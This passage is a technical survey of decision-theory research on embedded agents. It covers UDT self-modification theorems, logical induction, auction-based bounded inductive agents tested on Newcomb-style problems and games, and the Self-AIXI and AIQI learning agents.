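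A UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given only a fairness assumption: utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Under this assumption, every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same behaviour and the same expected utility. The paper treats this result as unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy in advance, so the agent never has to trust its own later decisions. It seeks a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

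UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses each response separately. But an agent caught in the red-button trap would have a reason to modify itself towards UDT 1.1. The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. This comes close to assuming that the agent already believes in its own decisions.

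The third theorem replaces that assumption with five more specific ones:

- *Limited self-modification:* a self-modifying action changes one response, to some other observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* modifying a response is worth the same as pretending to modify it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax:* when the agent leaves a later response to its own maximising, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair of responses it could name now.
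- *Action coordination:* the agent is certain that the later response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions result.

Suppose an agent in the coin problem can rewire itself before the flip so that it will pay on heads. Rewiring is worth $45, and by fine-grained fairness so is pretending to rewire and then paying anyway. The agent knows that it will use UDT 1.0 to respond to heads and trusts the result, so it also expects $45 without rewiring. An agent that updates on the flip expects nothing without rewiring, because it knows that it will refuse to pay.

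The theorems exclude only a strict preference for modification, so an agent could still modify itself when the options are tied. They also don't cover logical uncertainty, and the paper leaves open two problems that it puts in this category. The first is that faith in joint argmax is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The second is that the agent must have expectations about its own expectations, which a single probability distribution can't represent without special care.

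### Treating thoughts as observations

Demski and colleagues describe what a solution would need, beginning with a way to stop the inductor's bad early beliefs from doing too much harm. They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. If there are ten practice flips and all land heads, the probability of heads on the real flip is 11/12. The question is whether the agent should pay when the real flip lands heads.

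It depends on how the predictor reasons. Suppose it considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same ten flips. Paying is then worth

(11/12) × (−$10) + (1/12) × $100 = −$0.83,

and the agent should refuse. (It should pay whenever the probability of heads is below 10/11.) Suppose instead that the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice. Then the flips that the agent happened to see don't matter, and it should pay as in the original problem. So an updateless agent can make full use of evidence when the predictor does so too. The authors want the same for the results of computation, so that the agent acts on what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to.

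The agent needs something to count as an observation when it changes its mind by thinking. One proposal is to use the market's complete price list. But a sentence that states all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the market prices today, so the market has not yet priced the sentences that state possible future price lists.

Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* uses an extra rule to assign prices to these long sentences. Today's price of φ must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, each weighted by today's probability of the corresponding price list. If φ costs 50 cents today and will cost either 80 or 20 cents tomorrow, probabilities of one half each satisfy the rule. Every change in prices then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update on tomorrow's price list, which gives the agent a prior to go back to. However, the rule also allows the market to be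 certain that φ will cost 50 cents again tomorrow. Any change would then have probability zero, and the prior would be useless. Demski and colleagues therefore consider the proposal incomplete. They conjecture that a few more coherence conditions would make a tiling theorem possible. Earlier work by Soto and Demski with such conditions produced a version of UDT, though "not a very good one", and did not produce a tiling theorem.

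*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unsigned draft, claims to go further. It shows that if faith in joint argmax holds only up to an error ε, the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε, then argues that for a suitable learning agent the average error approaches zero over time. That would relax the least plausible of the five assumptions, but the main version still requires the probabilities of the agent's responses to different observations to be independent. An average that approaches zero also allows occasional days when the agent strongly prefers to modify itself, and one such day may be enough for it to make a permanent change. Demski and colleagues had pointed out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good because it never sees the full consequences in finite time.

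In *Coherent Care*, Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem, and he concedes that UDT has a real drawback. It yields an optimal procedure for each problem in a broad class only if someone supplies the prior, whereas evidential decision theory needs just the agent's current beliefs. One possible remedy is for the agent to carry its prior alongside its current beliefs. Demski still counts which mathematical truths the prior should include among the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT. The agent refuses to pay if the prior includes the trillionth digit of pi, but pays if the prior leaves that digit open.

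## Bounded inductive agents: learning which promises are kept

Most of the agents described so far need a value for every available action, including the ones they never take, and these values cause much of their trouble. The agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not need these values. As in logical induction, many efficient strategies compete and the successful ones gain influence. But here each strategy recommends an action and promises a reward instead of betting on sentences, and the agent learns which strategies keep their promises.

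On each day t the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The options can change daily and can depend on what the agent did before. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passes up, so the agent has no counterfactual beliefs that could be wrong. The agent aims only for today's reward and ignores how its choice affects later ones.

### Promises, estimates and tests

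Each day the agent outputs a choice and an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a program that also outputs two things, a recommended option and a promised reward h_t. The theory takes some class of hypotheses as given, usually all those that run within a certain time limit. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation:* for every ε > 0, the average of e_t − r_t over the first T days is at most ε from some T on.
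- *Coverage:* for every hypothesis in the class, either its promise exceeds the agent's estimate on only finitely many days, or the agent tests it and it fails.

A test of a hypothesis is a day on which the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over its test days so far. The hypothesis fails if its record falls without limit along the days when it promises more than the agent's estimate. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that keeps promising more only if it tests that hypothesis infinitely often.

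Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that estimates 0 every day never overestimates, and one that estimates 1 every day never has to test any promises. Satisfying both is harder, because coverage raises the agent's estimates to the level of every reliable promise, and the agent must then receive rewards that match those estimates on average.

Biased testing can mislead an agent that simply follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most in its tests. Suppose the agent can choose between 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days and between 0.6 and 0.9 on even days. One hypothesis always takes the larger number, and the other takes the smaller one on even days. If the agent tests the first only on odd days and the second only on even days, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises solve this because the first hypothesis can force a test on even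 days by promising 0.9. Random testing would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on the agent having randomness that its environment can't foresee.

### An auction for the two bills

Let the five-dollar bill be worth 0.5 and the ten-dollar bill 1, as before. Suppose an agent takes the five every day and correctly estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten, promise 1" promises more every day, so the agent must test it infinitely often. In each test the ten pays exactly 1, so the record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to reject the hypothesis. Its estimate must therefore be 1 on all but finitely many days. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must also earn 1 on average, which requires taking the ten on all but a vanishing share of days.

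To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues build one around a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a daily allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) on day n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always accumulate enough wealth to be tested again. But the combined allowance for all hypotheses on each day falls towards zero, and so does the resulting upper bound on the agent's average overestimation.

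Let "take the five, promise 0.5" be first on the list with a fortune of 9, like the rich trader who kept LIEDT away from the ten. Let "take the ten, promise 1" be second and start with nothing. The first hypothesis bids 0.5 and wins on the first four days. By day 5 the second has saved

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/16 = 0.52,

so it wins. The agent takes the ten, and the hypothesis pays 0.52 and collects 1. From day 6 it can afford to bid its full promise, and the agent takes the ten every day.

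The rich trader had used conditional contracts to keep the price of the ten low. The auction has nothing like them, so the fortune was useless. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the ten can only bid low and lose. A spurious proof that the ten is worthless is also harmless, because it can only lead a hypothesis to promise less. The rich hypothesis could hold on longer by promising 1 for the five, but it would lose 0.5 a day. Ignoring its allowance, it would have only 0.5 left after 17 days, even if it won every tie.

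The auction agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and no BRIA can avoid this unless it nearly always has only one option or estimates the maximum reward. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. This is the contrarian trick again, but here it shows only that the agent can't belong to its own class of hypotheses, and the theory doesn't require it to.

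### What these agents learn to earn

The argument about the ten works for any option with a guaranteed reward. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option each day and compute a reward L_t that the agent is sure to get by taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the L_t. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that could take a sure amount each day instead.

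A second theorem covers lotteries, including those whose outcome is a mathematical fact. Suppose the agent can take a known sum x_t or an option that pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, 0 or 1. Two kinds of hypothesis settle the matter for a BRIA:

1. "Take the sum, promise x_t" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x_t from some day on.
2. "Take the digit, promise slightly less than 0.5" earns 0.5 per test on average, so its record grows in spite of chance fluctuations. The estimate must therefore also approach at least 0.5.
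3. The agent must earn what it estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and the sum when x_t is above 0.5, with vanishingly rare exceptions.

In general, a BRIA earns at least the average of a lottery's means if the means are efficiently computable and the payoffs are pseudorandom. Pseudorandom here means that no rule the agent has time to compute can select days with a different average. The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent because it chooses the test days. If it could predict the digits, it could test the second hypothesis only when the digit was 0, which would make the hypothesis look bad. For truly random lotteries, the same result holds with probability one.

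The theory also handles options whose value depends on the agent's choice. In one example, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values and took the higher would contradict itself. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5, even though the other option would have paid 1 each time it did so, because any hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises more gets 0 when tested.

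### Newcomb's problem

If a perfect predictor foresees every choice, including those made as tests, an agent that one-boxes always finds the big box full. The theorem about guaranteed rewards then implies that a BRIA learns to one-box. Oesterheld and colleagues write that in simple problems of this kind their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, although they don't choose by maximising expected utility.

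Here the theory departs from the usual standard for agents that learn from repeated choices, which is to minimise *regret*, the gap between the best option's reward and the reward received. In one version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 but would have earned 1 by two-boxing, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret would require adopting the policy that earns least.

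The theorem about guaranteed rewards instead favors two-boxing if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's record and can't foresee the agent's tests. If an efficient hypothesis can compute the forecast before the choice, it can promise exactly what two-boxing will pay, so the agent must earn at least that much on average. One-boxing always pays less, so the agent two-boxes on nearly all days and earns little more than the small box, as LIEDT did.

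BRIAs do no better on the two problems in which LIEDT did badly because it acted on what it had observed. When a letter arrives from a blackmailer with perfect foresight, paying is sure to cost 1 and refusing 2, so a BRIA that faces such letters day after day learns to pay.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent always paid the $10 on heads. A hypothesis could promise $100 on tails, and on heads recommend refusing and promise $0. Both promises would hold, so the agent's estimates would have to match them, averaging $50. But the agent would earn only $45 on average, so it would be overestimating. The criterion therefore excludes the policy of always paying, even though that policy earns an average of $45 a round more than always refusing. Dropping conditional beliefs solves Garrabrant's first obstacle but not the second.

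### What two such agents can converge to

When two BRIAs play a game against each other every day, each cares only about the current round. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used before, that is 1, from defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a name that game theorists use for results showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible:

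- Each player's long-run average is at least its maximin payoff, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones, which always recommend the same move.
- Take any probability distribution over joint moves that gives each player strictly more than its maximin payoff. For any classes of hypotheses, some pair of BRIAs plays the joint moves with frequencies that converge to a distribution as close to it as one likes.

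Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it qualifies. The proof constructs the agents directly. For example, let both agents always estimate 1.5. On 90% of days they cooperate and test nothing. On each of the other days, one agent tests a move while its opponent plays whatever makes that move pay least, which in this game is always defecting. The hypothesis "defect, promise 3" then gets 1 in every test, and "cooperate, promise 2" gets 0. All hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 lose at least 0.5 per test, so their records fall without limit. If the four kinds of test day are equally common, each agent earns on average

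0.9 × 2 + 0.025 × (0 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 1.925,

which is more than it estimates. Rarer tests bring the average closer to 2.

These agents cooperate because each has found that it gets a low reward whenever it tries defecting. They ignore the future, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later punishment, as players in a repeated game might. Oesterheld and colleagues call the theorem compelling for this reason, and point out that agents that minimise regret necessarily end up defecting.

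But the construction depends on the opponent being able to predict tests, which it can do because both agents use the same source of randomness to decide who tests what. If one agent tested defection while the other cooperated as usual, the tester would get 3, the promise would hold, and cooperation would break down as it did in Garrabrant's example. The test record is also selective. "Cooperate, promise 2" is right on 90% of days and still fails, because the agent doesn't count those days as tests.

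The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two agents built around auctions would reach it. The criterion is equally compatible with outcomes barely better than mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of moves converge to mixed Nash or correlated equilibria. They also ask whether a stronger criterion could make the agents' estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA by combining a logical inductor with randomised actions.

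### The price of a test

Exploring doesn't correct every wrong belief an agent has about its options, but *Embedded Agency* points out that nothing seems to guarantee realistic beliefs without it. BRIAs explore more selectively than an agent that tries every action at a fixed rate. They need to test an action only if some hypothesis promises more for it than they already expect. In the example with the two bills, testing can stop once the estimate reaches 1, because no hypothesis can promise more.

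The auction also keeps tests of false promises rare. Suppose the best option reliably gives a reward of 0.8, and the first hypothesis on the list promises 1 for an option that gives nothing. Each test costs that hypothesis more than 0.8. Its allowance adds up to about 14.4 over the first million days, enough for at most 17 tests, and 28.2 over the first trillion, enough for at most 35. The agent follows the highest bidder every day and every win counts as a test, so exploring isn't separate from choosing. This partly answers Garrabrant's worry that an exploring agent takes the same action for two different reasons.

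Testing a hypothesis even once can still be fatal. If a hypothesis keeps recommending that the agent drink from an unlabelled bottle and promising more than the agent expects, the criterion requires the agent to drink infinitely often. The theory cannot represent the damage, since it assumes that the next decision always comes and that only today's reward matters. An action that earns a reward of 1 today counts as excellent even if it ruins every later day.

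The criterion requires nothing of a choice that comes only once. A BRIA remains a BRIA if its choices and estimates for the first million days are replaced with arbitrary ones, provided later rewards stay the same. The theory does have an advantage over methods that need the same situation to recur, because a hypothesis can be a general rule, such as "take the larger sum", and be tested on many different problems. An agent can then apply a well-tested rule to a new problem, but no theorem guarantees that the rule will work on that day.

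### Plans that take several days

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an essay on extending the auction to longer plans, credits Oesterheld with having "brilliantly solved" the problem of untaken actions. It then considers rewards that depend on a whole series of decisions. A hypothesis with a good three-day plan needs to control all three days, because a slightly higher bid from another hypothesis on the second day could wreck the plan. One solution is to let hypotheses buy a series of actions together with the reward that follows.

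The auction then needs a rule about resale. If owners can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy long stretches cheaply and live on the income, and the others may never outbid it. This brings back the influence of starting wealth. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a different problem appears. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The plan is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis would pay up to 10 for it. But a "hyena" can wait for the flip, buy the plan for 11 if the coin lands heads, and leave it alone if it lands tails. The sensible hypothesis now expects

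½ × 11 + ½ × 5 = 8,

so it bids at most 8, and an action worth only 9 can win the auction.

After heads, competition between hyenas might push the price up towards 15, but the rules don't guarantee that. The essay suggests letting the first hypothesis make its bids conditional on the coin, though the hypothesis would then have to track many details that don't matter to its plan. The essay also suggests a separate prediction market that supplies the bidders with accurate beliefs, but if the two markets are too closely connected, the old problems of agents built on logical inductors could return.

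### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Two related designs handle long-term plans from the start. Both descend from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses actions by searching through all its possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this search with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, also has a self-model, which is a second mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. For each available action, the agent calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The self-model learns from that choice, so the next calculation can assume slightly better behaviour later.

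Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. The proof relies on two "grain of truth" assumptions, that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses about the world and that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself. They leave open which interesting classes of policies satisfy the second assumption. They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy" (roughly, that one unusual action doesn't lead to situations where the agent falls much further short of the best possible performance), and conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases.

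Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this last assumption by making Self-AIXI explore at a small constant rate, which causes a small permanent shortfall. Their own agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment or of its policy. It predicts the *return* that will follow each action, meaning the total reward over a fixed number of steps, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except when it explores. Each return is known only after many steps, so AIQI inserts past returns into its history only at regular intervals and uses a separate predictor for each position in the cycle.

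Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance ε, a suitably designed AIQI eventually stays within about ε of the best achievable performance, with probability one. If each step's reward counts for 90% of the one before and ε is 0.1, their conditions allow at most one exploration step in 1,000 and require returns measured over 66 steps. The grain-of-truth condition requires each predictor's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of the returns that AIQI's own behaviour produces, even though this behaviour depends on the predictor. A reflective oracle can supply such a class of hypotheses if a program with the oracle can also simulate the environment and AIQI may break ties at random.

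Several AIQI agents that meet these conditions converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they care almost only about the current round of a prisoner's dilemma, they must therefore defect nearly all the time, unlike the BRIAs in the folk theorem.

The guarantee compares AIQI with the best policy from its present situation onwards, so it holds trivially after an irreparable mistake. AIQI tries every action at a constant rate, so it will eventually make any such mistake that a single action can cause. Catt and colleagues cite a similar result that agents achieving strong forms of long-run optimality die with certainty.

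AIQI can also misjudge a plan by relying on someone else's record of carrying it out. Kim and Lee describe an environment where a safe first move leads to a reward of, say, 0.3, while a risky one leads to a reward of 1 if the agent makes every later move correctly and to nothing otherwise. Suppose AIQI learns from the history of a predecessor that completed the risky sequence 15% of the time. It predicts a reward of 0.15 for the risky move and, if it then takes over, chooses the safe move except when exploring. The prediction is accurate for the predecessor, but AIQI would be choosing the later moves itself.
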